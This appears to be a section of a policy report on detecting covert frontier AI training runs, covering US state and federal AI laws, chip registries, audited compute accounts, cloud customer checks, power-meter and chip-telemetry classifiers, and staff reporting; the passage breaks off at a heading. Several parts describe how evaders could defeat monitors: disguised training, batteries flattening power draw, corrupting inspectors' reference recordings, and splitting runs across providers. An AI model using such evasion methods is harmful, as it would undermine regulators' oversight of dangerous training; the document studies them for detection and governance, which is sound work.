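California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Center Forward (2026). It applies to any developer that has trained or started to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Its duties can therefore begin during training, but it does not require developers to announce the run. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. All covered developers must publish a report when they release a model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents. The deadline for reporting an incident is 15 days, according to AlgeriaTech's *Three Laws, Three Philosophies*.

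New York and Illinois have since passed related laws. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the three laws as an apparently coordinated set, in which New York's RAISE Act combines incident reporting with an oversight office and Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, adds independent third-party audits. The auditors examine a developer's safety practices and have no mandate to look for undeclared training runs, though they might come across one.

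CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks. These frameworks make sense as a guard against carelessness at well-known companies, but they do little to expose a project nobody knows about.

### What the bills in Congress would add

The FRONTIER Act went to committee in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Large frontier developers would register with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The Commerce Secretary could also suspend the development of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, which would be hard to do unless the government knew about the development.

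Registration would miss many covert developers. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a large developer as one that, with its affiliates, has had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, renting 30,000 chips for 96 days costs about $138 million. A new company that did nothing else would not have to register. It would owe a public report when it released the model, and if it never released the model and had no safety incident, it would owe nothing. (Even a registered developer would be registering itself and not its individual runs.)

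The July text would also let the Under Secretary raise the compute threshold but not lower it. This is a problem for detection, because the threshold needs to fall over time as efficiency improves.

Trahan has since revised the bill, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the new version with two others. Unlike the July text, none of the three would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, uses them. It would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, require companies to stay within bounds on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is the most obvious such input, and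 CAISI could not enforce a bound on it without knowing how much each company used. However, most of the Act would take effect only after 18 months, which is long enough for a developer to complete four training runs of the longest length practical at today's pace of progress.

Senator Mark Warner's bill, the Secure AI Act, also depends on a model's release. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes the bill's requirement to give the National Security Agency access to a model at least 21 days before the model enters commerce.

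| Law or bill | Status | Does it cover training itself? |
|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023 | Rescinded January 2025 | Yes. Developers had to report runs above 10²⁶, including planned ones |
| EU AI Act | In force | Partly. Notice can fall due during training, but only for models meant for the EU market |
| California SB 53 | In force | Partly. Duties can start with training, but there is no duty to report the run |
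| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | Not directly. They centre on incidents and safety practices |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | In committee, since revised | Partly. Large developers register, and the government can halt development |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced December 2026 | Not directly. Approval applies to release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Partly. Tests come before internal use, and CAISI could limit inputs |

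### What declarations do when a hider stays silent

None of these rules would make a determined evader report its compute, but reports from everyone else are still useful because they reduce the number of suspects.

Suppose that 1,000 buildings in a country draw enough power for a large training run, and one of them houses a covert run. The owners of 990 innocent buildings have declared what they do there. Investigators have a test that flags 80% of covert runs and 5% of innocent sites. If they test all 1,000 buildings, they will flag about 50 innocent ones, and fewer than 2% of the alarms will be real. If they test only the ten undeclared buildings, about 64% of the alarms will be real. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that the covert run is in an undeclared building. Testing only undeclared buildings would miss a developer that declared its site and then ran an undeclared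 job there.

A duty to declare also changes what investigators have to prove. Keeping 30,000 chips in an anonymous building is not in itself illegal unless the law requires people to declare their hardware or their training runs. If it does, inspectors can treat a missing declaration as a violation and act on it before they have reconstructed the run. California's law requires neither kind of declaration.

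Anyone who files a false declaration also risks detection, because investigators can compare it with the seller's invoices, the site's electricity use and the cloud provider's bills. The declaration would have to be consistent with all three sets of records, which are held by other parties.

Comparisons like these need an agreed way of counting compute. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose seven principles for accounting standards and warn that technical ambiguities in measuring compute could create loopholes. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, for example, counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, but doesn't mention compute a developer uses to generate training data with another model.

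### Chip accounting

An evader can refuse to declare a chip, but the chip's maker will already have a record of it. Chip accounting compares the number of chips made and sold, minus those that have broken, with the number that owners declare. Nuclear inspectors do the same with uranium and plutonium and call the difference "material unaccounted for".

Some difference will appear even when nobody cheats, because records contain mistakes. Suppose there are 5 million chips on the books and the errors in the count follow a normal distribution with standard error σ. To keep false alarms to 5%, the central body should raise an alarm only when the gap exceeds 1.645σ. If 30,000 chips really are missing, the measured gap will scatter around 30,000, and it will exceed the alarm level 95% of the time only if that level is at least 1.645σ below 30,000. So

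1.645σ + 1.645σ = 30,000, which gives σ ≈ 9,100 chips.

That is 0.18% of the total, and the alarm level is a gap of about 15,000 chips. Larger errors quickly make the method useless:

| Standard error | In chips | Chance of noticing 30,000 missing | Smallest gap noticed 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18% | 9,100 | 95% | 30,000 |
| 1% | 50,000 | 15% | 164,000 |
| 5% | 250,000 | 6% | 822,000 |

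With a 5% error, the central body would notice the missing chips 6% of the time and raise a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing was missing, so its check would be barely better than chance.

Present estimates are nowhere near 0.18%. Epoch AI has yet to link about 22% of the world's frontier AI chips to a named owner, and even the million or so that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to stay untraced would be 5%. (An untraced share is not the same thing as a standard error, since nearly all of those chips presumably belong to ordinary businesses. But a million untraced chips could include 33 clusters of 30,000.)

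Random counting errors largely cancel when owners' reports are added together. If 500 owners hold 10,000 chips each, and each miscounts by about 200 independently of the rest, the total is off by about 200 × √500 ≈ 4,500 chips. Errors that all owners make in the same direction add up instead. If every owner forgets to count the 0.5% of its chips stored as spares, the total is 25,000 short, which is enough to set off a false alarm.

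Scrapped chips are harder to deal with. If 2% of the chips fail each year, owners will legitimately write off 100,000 of them, and an operator could hide 30,000 working chips by reporting that they had failed. The central body would have to require owners either to prove that they had destroyed the failed chips or to hand them in.

### Registries and location checks

A registry of individual chips would avoid much of these statistical problems. Inspectors have to measure plutonium in a tank with instruments, but they can count chips. If each chip has a serial number and its maker gives the central body the list, that body can identify which chips are missing instead of estimating how many.

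Serial numbers also make spot checks surprisingly powerful. Suppose owners have declared all 5 million chips, but 30,000 of them, or 0.6%, are not where the registry places them. An inspector who checks *n* chips at random finds at least one absent with probability

1 − 0.994ⁿ,

which reaches 95% at about 500 checks. This assumes that the inspector can pick any chip in any building in any country, and that the owner can't put a copied serial number on a substitute. Neither would be easy to arrange. Some absences will also be innocent, such as a chip away for repair, so a single absence should prompt a closer look rather than an accusation.

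Inspectors could do part of their work remotely by checking where chips are. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the round trip was at most 2,000 km and the chip is no more than 1,000 km away. This can show that a chip is still in roughly the right part of the world, but it can't distinguish one warehouse in Texas from another. A slow reply is weak evidence that the chip has moved, because network congestion also causes delays. The method fails if someone can extract the key and use it to reply from elsewhere.

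### Tracking chips instead of hunting for buildings

Chip tracking still looks more promising than searching for secret data centres. Searches fail at small sites, but a developer who spreads a run over thousands of them needs at least as many chips as for a run at one site, so no fewer chips would be missing from the accounts. Tracking also means watching far fewer places, because a handful of companies make almost all the advanced chips and their memory, while there are thousands of data centres. And because developers have to obtain chips before training on them, tracking could reveal missing chips in time to stop a run.

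However, a longer run helps an evader here too. The 740-day run that becomes practical under a strict agreement needs only 3,900 H100s. To detect those by subtraction with the same error rates as before, the central body would need a standard error of about 1,200 chips, or 0.024% of 5 million.

The millions of chips already in use are a more immediate problem. A new registry would have to compile its initial inventory from old sales records and owners' declarations. Ownership can be hard to trace even when nobody is hiding a training run. AI Now Institute's *Require Full-Deal Transparency* describes how large technology companies fund data centres through separate legal entities, which keeps the deals off their balance sheets. A registry would therefore have to record who uses the chips as well as who legally owns them. The gap in records of old chips will narrow only as those chips wear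 out or become too outdated to be worth running.

Smuggling creates a different gap in the accounts, because a chip maker's records usually stop at the first buyer. Hashim and colleagues report that in December 2026 members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive about the diversion of chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. If owners had to report every resale to a registry, the last registered owner would at least be accountable for a missing chip.

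Chips from factories outside the system are the hardest case. Lawfare reports that an American rule of January 2026 could let China acquire nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents, roughly twice what Chinese factories were expected to produce that year, which implies Chinese output of about 450,000. (The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same rated speed.) An outside estimate of Chinese output that was 7% too low would miss 30,000 chips. The legal imports would appear in their makers' sales records, but the central body would need Chinese cooperation to learn where they went.

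Chip accounting is therefore most likely to work against private companies that buy from the known makers. It would work between states that can each make their own chips only if a treaty gave each side access to the other's factory records, and probably to the factories too.

### Audited accounts of what the chips are doing

A complete registry still wouldn't show how a company uses its chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies publish audited accounts of how they use their compute. These would be used to verify a slowdown in which companies move compute from research that makes AI more capable to other work, such as serving customers. Such accounts could also help enforce the compute-allocation requirements in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*.

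Under Dean and Larsen's scheme, a company logs every job on its chips. Each entry gives the chip-hours used, the type of chip, the time and the user, and entries for research jobs also point to the code and datasets. The company converts the hours to a common unit such as H100-equivalents, sorts the jobs by purpose and estimates how much of its compute was idle. It then publishes the share of compute in each category, perhaps every two weeks, along with any unresolved discrepancies and descriptions of, say, 30 randomly chosen projects outside capabilities research. A third-party auditor checks the result. In one of their example disclosures, research to improve capabilities accounts for 64% of compute, serving customers for 19% and idle chips for 7%.

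Dean and Larsen don't think this basic version could withstand a company that was trying to cheat. They estimate that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under significant adversarial pressure. This is a judgement about a system that nobody has built. If it is right, and the 6% is a share of all the company's compute, then what fits inside the error depends on the size of the company:

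| Company's chips (H100-equivalents) | 6% of them | Time to complete 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 6,000 | 16 months |
| 500,000 | 30,000 | 96 days |
| 1 million | 60,000 | 48 days |
| 5 million | 300,000 | 10 days |

At today's pace of progress, the longest practical run is about four and a half months, so a company would need about 350,000 H100-equivalents to hide a 10²⁶-FLOP run in this way. Audited accounts could therefore be quite a strong check on a medium-sized company, but a company with 5 million H100-equivalents could hide a 10²⁷-FLOP run in 96 days.

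Frequent reports might improve on this. Honest mistakes should sometimes overstate a category and sometimes understate it, so they would partly cancel over the seven reports that cover a 96-day run. A hidden run would skew the figures in the same direction every time. But an auditor would have trouble telling a hidden run from an innocent bias that recurs in every report. Idle compute deserves particular suspicion, since the 7% in the example is more than a hidden run would need.

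Dean and Larsen suggest starting with the frameworks that SB 53 already requires and then moving the disclosures to a channel with real liability, such as financial reports. Executives who might have to answer for a false figure would then also have a reason to search their own company for errors, and perhaps for projects nobody had told them about.

Dean and Larsen are especially worried that companies will cheat by misclassifying research jobs or using compute outside their own accounts. They want companies to state explicitly that they do neither. For a covert training run, outside compute is the greater danger. If a company rents 30,000 chips through an intermediary and never enters them in its database, its accounts will still balance. The cloud provider's bill is the record most likely to reveal the omission.

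## Signals from cloud providers and power meters

Cloud providers are promising sentinels for their customers' training runs because they have billing records for the chips they rent out, even if a developer leaves those chips out of its own accounts. A provider that trains models in its own data centre could edit its own records, so checking on it requires evidence it can't edit, and power meters are the leading candidate for providing that.

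### What a provider already knows

Cloud providers keep detailed records for commercial reasons. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose in *Governing Through the Cloud* using these records for regulation, with providers acting as record keepers, verifiers and sometimes enforcers. Ansari (2026) rates billing and usage records as "currently deployable" in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the highest of four grades of technical readiness.

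| Record | Why the provider has it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Name, billing address, card details, internet addresses | Payment and fraud checks | Who is renting, or claims to be |
| Number and type of chips, and for how long | The customer has to reserve them | The largest run the customer could have completed |
| Traffic between servers, and how they are linked | Maintenance | Whether the chips are working on one job |
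| Data entering and leaving | Maintenance | Whether the job exchanges results with another site |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Only some providers collect this | Whether the work resembles training |

Providers don't normally collect the customer's code, data or training settings, since that would breach the customer's privacy.

Chip-hours alone put a ceiling on the size of a run. An H100's rated speed is about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, so a customer can't reach 10²⁶ FLOP with fewer than

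10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 3,600) ≈ 28 million H100-hours,

or 14 million with 8-bit numbers. The 96-day example run uses 69 million. A provider could rule out every smaller customer without looking at what any of them compute. Ansari describes a proposal for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of the legal limit.

Renting out chips also gives a provider more control than selling them. Heim and Egan note in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* that export controls on physical chips give no direct control over resale, whereas a cloud provider can restrict access by country.

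### Checking who the customer is

A cloud provider can't establish who is behind an account from a name and a working credit card. "Know your customer" rules require banks to check more than that, and *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) recommended that the US government require the same of companies that rent out AI compute. Microsoft had already suggested something similar. As Ansari describes it, the provider would verify who ultimately owns the customer, who its key staff are and what it wants the chips for.

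Ownership checks can reveal that several unremarkable accounts belong to one developer. Investigators can also compare a customer's stated purpose with its activity. If a customer has declared weather forecasting but its chips appear to be training a language model, investigators can ask about that specific discrepancy.

Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* describes a case that such checks might have caught. Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used Nvidia A100 and H100 chips remotely through Amazon Web Services. Whoever sold the access presumably had a bill for it, but the arrangement came to light only when Reuters journalists combed through Chinese procurement documents. (A careful evader would publish no such documents, and might rent through a company whose registered owner is a stand-in.)

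### Who controls the machines

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, distinguish two kinds of evader. One is a tenant, who controls the programs it runs but not the operating system or the hardware. The provider can read the chips' built-in instruments directly, and the tenant can influence the readings only by changing its workload.

An operator controls all the software, including whatever software reports the readings to a regulator. It could invent the numbers, or replay a recording of innocent work while the chips do something else. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, conclude that no improvement in the classifier can fix this. Rahman and Tajdari's method would need three protections against a dishonest operator:

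- the monitor must read the instruments through a path that the operator can't alter;
- the chip must sign each reading together with a fresh random number, as in a location check, so that nobody can replay an old one;
- the monitoring program must prove when it starts that nobody has replaced it with a more forgiving version.

Building these into chips will take time. Ansari cites an estimate that a related mechanism, a secure counter of the operations a chip performs, would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips have it.

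The alternative is for inspectors to attach their own instrument outside the chip. They have to make sure nobody tampers with it, and they need access to the building. Gargiulo and Kulp expect inspectors would probably need a continuous presence there. But an operator can't fake the readings in software and can change them only by changing what the hardware does.

### Why training looks different from serving a model

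Each training step begins with a forward pass, in which the model processes a batch of text and makes predictions. A backward pass then calculates how to adjust every parameter. The forward pass takes roughly 2 FLOP per parameter per token and the backward pass takes roughly 4, which add up to the 6 in the earlier formula for training compute. Serving a model to users requires only the forward pass, so training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token, and roughly three times as much energy.

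Training, unlike inference, includes an optimiser update, which changes the parameters after the backward pass. Memory speed limits this stage, so the chip does little arithmetic and its power draw dips briefly.

In a large training cluster, the chips have to exchange results before they can continue, so their power use rises and falls together, about once a second. Published measurements suggest that computing takes up 55–80% of each cycle and that power drops by about 30% while the chips synchronise. Inference servers continually add and remove users' requests, which spreads the variation in their power use over many frequencies.

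Training also lasts for weeks. According to Ansari, BLOOM, an open language model, used about 3,600 kWh a day during training, a steady draw of about 150 kW. But climate simulations and financial models can draw steady power too, so a monthly electricity bill isn't enough to identify training.

A single snapshot of a chip's activity isn't enough to identify training. Rahman and Tajdari measured how much arithmetic various workloads did for each byte they moved from memory. Of 286 non-training configurations, 101 fell within the range typical of training. Changes in the readings over time are more useful evidence.

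### Reading the chips' own instruments

Computer scientists have known for some years that software can recognise AI training when nobody is hiding it. Ansari cites 95% accuracy on one set of records from an academic supercomputer. Rahman and Tajdari wanted to know what happens when someone is hiding the training.

The researchers ran 1,404 workloads on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop card to the B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as cryptocurrency mining, rendering and scientific simulation. They disguised 421 of the training runs. They recorded nine built-in readings from the chips every second, including power, temperature and memory use. A random forest, which combines the votes of hundreds of decision trees, classified each 30-second window of readings.

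On runs it had not learned from, the classifier had a sensitivity of 98.9% and a specificity of 96.9%. It therefore wrongly flagged about 3% of windows that contained no training, a rate that would produce many false alarms across a large fleet. After learning from eight of the nine chip models, it also recognised undisguised training on the ninth almost perfectly.

These figures include disguises the classifier was trained on. Regulators are more interested in new disguises, so Rahman and Tajdari repeatedly trained the classifier on 19 of their 20 families of disguise and tested it on the remaining one. It detected 92% of the held-out disguises on average, but less than 90% for five families and only 43% for the hardest. Training on other disguises mattered, since a version trained without any detected just 6% of one simple type and none of another.

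The 43% is somewhat less alarming than it looks. The attackers had a copy of an earlier classifier to study, and they trained only a small set of parameters added to an existing model, mixed with a lot of inference, which is far from training a frontier model from scratch. When training used several chips at once, the classifier detected at least 99.6% of it, even with an unfamiliar disguise, because coordination between chips leaves more traces. However, none of the multi-chip disguises came from the round in which the attackers could study the classifier, so a regulator should keep its classifier secret.

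A cheap smart plug proved a useful check on the AI chip's own power readings in Rahman and Tajdari's test of one desktop computer. Some disguises made the computer's ordinary processor work much harder, so the rest of the machine drew 180–230 W instead of the usual 68–80 W. A meter at the wall picks up this extra power, which the chip's own instruments don't measure.

### A meter on the whole building

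In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested whether a single meter could detect training in an entire data centre. Companies keep real measurements at this scale private, so the researchers simulated them. In the simulation, one large job accounts for 90% of the peak power used for AI computing, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs share the rest. The detector has five minutes of readings to determine whether the large job is training or declared inference.

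Searching for the once-a-second rhythm at a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs whose rhythm was perfectly steady, but only 23% of those whose rhythm drifted moderately. Real clusters drift because each step finishes only when the slowest chip does, and chips slow down when they overheat or their network links get congested.

The researchers therefore borrowed a method from sonar that follows a wandering tone. It cuts the five minutes into 36 overlapping frames and measures how far each of 23 frequencies stands out from the background in each frame. It then looks for the sequence of frequencies, one per frame, that gives the highest score

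V = (1/36) × (total prominence along the path − total number of frequency steps jumped).

Noise also has a strongest frequency in every frame, but that frequency jumps around, and the penalty for following the jumps cancels most of the gain. A slowly drifting rhythm requires few jumps, so it incurs little penalty. In one example, inference scored 0.73, below the alarm level of about 0.91.

The tracker, with its alarm level set to give 1% false alarms, detected every undisguised run when the drift was small or moderate, and 96% of them when it was extreme. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over half a second or less. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. An ordinary billing meter would not work, but suitable meters are not unusual, and inspectors could clamp one onto an existing supply cable.

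The simulated operator then tried eight kinds of disguise at various strengths. The tracker still detected at least 95% of five-minute windows in 43 of 46 combinations. The most effective disguise, which made the training steps irregular, hid up to 73% of windows. But real runs last much longer than five minutes, so the verifier can accumulate evidence over many windows.

To do this, the detector compares each window's score with the scores of 5,000 innocent windows. If *p* is the share of innocent windows that scored at least as high, the window receives a weight of

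e = 1 ÷ (2√*p*).

The detector multiplies the weights together as the day goes on and raises an alarm if the product passes 1,000. A window that only 1% of innocent ones could match has a weight of 5, so five of these in a row give 3,125 and set off the alarm after 25 minutes. A typical innocent window, with *p* = 0.5, has a weight of about 0.7 and shrinks the product. In an innocent building, *p* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the average weight is

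∫₀¹ 1/(2√*p*) d*p* = 1.

The product therefore does not grow on average. If the windows are independent, the chance that it ever passes 1,000 is at most one in 1,000, however long the meter runs.

Against the strongest disguise, this test detected 44% of runs within an hour and 87% within a day. For nearly all of the other 13%, the product didn't tend to grow, so this test would probably never have raised an alarm.

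In a small training experiment on real hardware, the strongest disguise needed 93% more compute to produce an equally good model. If the same held for the 96-day example, the operator would need about 58,000 chips instead of 30,000, or 185 days instead of 96. At today's pace of progress, 185 days is longer than the longest practical run, and another 28,000 chips would be harder to keep out of a chip registry. However, the model in the experiment had 30 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model, so the result may not hold at frontier scale.

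Batteries are a bigger worry, because a large enough one between the chips and the meter could flatten the load without slowing the training. The simulation didn't include one. Operators may install batteries for innocent reasons, since the swings in training power are also a nuisance to the electricity grid. Inspectors could respond by metering the power between the battery and the chips, or by metering the battery itself, which would have to charge and discharge in time with the training.

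The tracker can also detect a regular cycle that doesn't come from training, since large batches of inference or a chip's own power controls can produce one.

### A clamp on one chip's cable

A meter closer to the chip picks up more detail. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen before. They also tested four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28–69%. The classifier detected only 48–88% of training under one unfamiliar disguise, but adding a rule based on the brief power dip during the optimiser update raised detection to at least 98%.

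Classifiers of this sort learn from examples of training, including any disguises their designers thought of. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead tests a monitor that learns from permitted workloads. The operator declares everything the chip is allowed to do, inspectors record the current while it does those things, and the monitor raises an alarm at anything else. The monitor repeatedly splits the recorded data at random and counts how many splits it takes to isolate each five-second window. Unusual windows take fewer splits.

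Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 as it ran a small language model. On the test day, the chip repeatedly switched from permitted inference to training, for between five seconds and four minutes at a time. The monitor detected all 188 training episodes that Kimpson scored, typically within three seconds, though it had been given no examples of training.

It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The chip was idle for all but 28 minutes of that time, and idling is easy to recognise. There were no false alarms during the 28 minutes of live inference, but so short a test can't rule out a high rate. If false alarms arrive at random at a rate of *r* per hour, the chance of seeing none in 0.475 hours is e^(−0.475*r*), which only falls to 5% at

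*r* = 3.0 ÷ 0.475 ≈ 6.3 per hour.

The true rate during inference could therefore be zero or several an hour.

The weak point is the reference recording, because inspectors have to make it on the operator's chips. When Kimpson left idling out of the reference entirely, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of idle time, which any inspector would have noticed. Other omissions can go unnoticed. The monitor learns what permitted work looks like from one set of recordings and sets its alarm level using another. When idling and one kind of inference were missing from the first set but idling was still in the second, the alarm level rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes. It also raised no false alarms, so it appeared to be working perfectly.

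A dishonest operator could cause a silent failure by running some training during the recording. About a minute and a half of training, mixed into 28 minutes of the recordings that set the alarm level, was enough to completely hide training disguised in one particular way. Inspectors would have to witness the recording and be sure that the chip was doing only what the operator said. They would also have to return on several days, because in a rough check, references made from a few minutes of one day's inference flagged 29% of the inference on other days.

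As with sentinel herds, the absence of an alarm is evidence that no training took place only if the monitor could have detected it. Kimpson recommends testing the monitor by running known training on the chip and checking for an alarm. Tests with plain training revealed the fault in the monitor that had missed all 188 episodes, but not in the one the operator had corrupted, which still detected plain training but missed disguised training. The test therefore has to resemble what an evader would do.

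An alarm from this monitor also shows only that the chip ran an undeclared workload. Undeclared non-AI work, such as large matrix multiplications, kept the monitor in alarm 99.8% of the time. Such alarms may be acceptable under a treaty that requires operators to declare every workload, but they would be a nuisance in a commercial cloud, where customers run whatever they like.

### From eight chips to thirty thousand

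None of these experiments shows how well detection would work on a real frontier cluster over several months. Rahman and Tajdari's largest machines had eight chips, and all their runs totaled about 117 chip-hours, compared with 69 million for the example run. Kimpson used one chip. The building-scale results come from a simulation whose longest test covered one day.

A larger cluster may help the verifier in some ways, since the rhythm of training comes from many chips working in step. A longer monitoring period probably won't help, because over several months an operator replaces hardware, updates software and takes on new kinds of work, and each change could produce false alarms or require a new reference recording. The cost of attaching a probe to each of 30,000 chips is also unknown, as is whether one probe could cover several.

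The experiments also tested fairly traditional forms of training. None of the four studies included a method that developers now use for much of their later training, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. Generating the attempts is inference, so this work should look like a mixture of training and inference.

### Runs divided among providers

A developer could try to stay below every provider's reporting threshold by splitting a training run among several providers. The developer might move a partly trained model from one provider to the next, or train with several at once and combine the results. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, compare this tactic to breaking up a bank transfer to avoid anti-money-laundering rules.

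Suppose a developer splits 10²⁶ FLOP into 20 equal jobs and places four with each of five providers. Each provider records 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the limit, so it has nothing to report. Someone would have to add the five records to see the total. Seferis and Fist therefore assume that providers report large jobs to each other or to a central body.

Their method starts with a coarse filter that checks whether each job's total compute, speed and bandwidth between servers exceed set levels. A job that exceeds all three counts as training, and one that exceeds only some is "potentially training". For a legal limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, they suggest setting the level for a single job at 10²⁴, because small jobs can add up. The central body then combines each customer's suspicious jobs, whether they ran one after another or at the same time with data passing between them, and orders an inspection if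 the total compute or speed is too high.

The proposed speed threshold is low enough that anyone below it would need at least three or four years to train a frontier model. Completing 10²⁶ FLOP in three years takes about 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, or 2,600 H100s at the efficiency assumed earlier. A threshold at that speed would cover even the 740-day runs that might become practical under a strict agreement.

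The argument is basically sensible, because a tenant can disguise a job by adding fake activity but can't avoid the computing the job needs. However, many innocent customers also do a lot of computing. A thousand H100s can reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, so plenty of inference services would count as potential training. Seferis and Fist accept the extra inspections because, they argue, only a few companies can afford frontier training. A classifier like Rahman and Tajdari's could reduce the number of inspections, provided that tenants can't fool it.

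Providers must also identify the same customer consistently across their records. Seferis and Fist suggest using codes instead of legal names to protect privacy, but if each provider invents its own codes, the central body can't add up a customer's records across providers. It would have to issue the codes itself or have providers derive them from a verified owner, so pooling depends on accurate customer checks.

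Seferis and Fist argue that the method is feasible but didn't test it on real records. They note that it could fail if the separate parts of a training run hardly communicate. For the 500-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, one full exchange of parameters at two bytes each is about a terabyte. Even methods that communicate 500 times less often would still send a terabyte at regular intervals, which a cloud provider could notice in its traffic records. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, warn that newer methods make divided runs more likely and harder to detect. Rahman's simulated evader buys its own hardware instead of using cloud providers, so pooled cloud records would contain nothing about it.

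Seferis and Fist also assume that fewer than ten providers in the world can host frontier training. Pooling is manageable with so few providers, but they are in several jurisdictions, and one large provider outside the pool could host the whole run. Seferis and Fist consider the political problems harder than the technical ones.

### Customer checks in law

The 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, included identity checks on foreign customers of US cloud providers. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wrote in June that cloud providers had "no binding obligation to verify their customers" or to share what they knew with the government. It thought providers probably collected some information about their largest customers anyway.

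In the same month, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act. According to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026), the bill would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, though a provider might have good commercial reasons not to. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025) goes further, with a section on customer-identification requirements and sample text for a law.

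The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a binding rule on 19 November 2026, although its purpose is export control. BIS (2026) describes it as a way to stop foreign customers from using data centres in third countries to get around chip restrictions. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

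To comply, a data centre will have to find out who ultimately owns its large customers, which is much of what a know-your-customer scheme would require. But the licence requirement depends on where the owner is based, not on whether the customer is training a model, so an American company that rents 30,000 chips from an American provider for an undeclared training run doesn't need a licence.

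## Reports from staff and embedded evaluators

An engineer on that American company's project would know things that no bill or power meter can reveal, such as what the chips are training, what the managers want the model for, and perhaps that they have decided not to tell the regulator. Instruments can sometimes distinguish training from inference, but unlike someone who was in the meeting, they can't distinguish a forgotten form from deliberate concealment.

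Scher lists whistleblowers first among eight ways of finding covert projects, based on an informal judgement of benefits and drawbacks. Whistleblowing ranks highly because it needs no new technology and intrudes on few people's privacy. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective means of detecting secret projects.

Many staff won't know whether their company has declared a run, because lawyers usually handle such filings. A regulator could let anyone ask anonymously whether a particular site or project is on its register. Otherwise, an engineer might work on an undeclared run for months, assuming someone had done the paperwork.

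### How many people would have to know

Suppose *n* people know that a run is covert, and each reports it with probability *p* in a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report in a year follows the same formula as influenza coverage:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For a period of *t* years, the exponent becomes *nt*. These values of *n* and *p* are illustrative:

| People who know | Yearly chance that each reports | Chance of a report in a year | In 96 days | In 740 days |
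|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1% | 87% | 41% | 98% |
| 200 | 0.1% | 18% | 5% | 33% |
| 20 | 1% | 18% | 5% | 33% |

Reports from staff therefore work best against the long, slow runs that are hardest to detect from their chips or electricity use. The figures in the 96-day column are slightly pessimistic, since some people will know of the plan while the data centre is still under construction.

The independence assumption is a bigger problem. A manager who hires only believers lowers *p* for the whole team, and so does a government that jails leakers. Suppose there is an even chance that the staff are so loyal or so frightened that none of them will ever report, and an even chance that each reports with probability 2%. The average is still 1%, but the chance that any of the 200 reports within a year falls from 87% to 49%, and adding more staff cannot raise it above 50%. In general, uncertainty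 about a *p* that everyone shares always makes the chance of a report lower than the formula gives for the average *p*, because the formula rises more and more slowly as *p* increases.

Compartments reduce *n* instead. If 180 of the 200 staff believe they are working on an ordinary declared project, only the other 20 have anything to report. Scher describes a possible countermeasure in which five or more employees from different divisions periodically sign a statement that no prohibited research is under way. Having to sign gives them a reason to ask questions first. Scher thinks this would be cheap but would fail against a highly competent adversary.

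### What fraud and weapons programmes suggest about *p*

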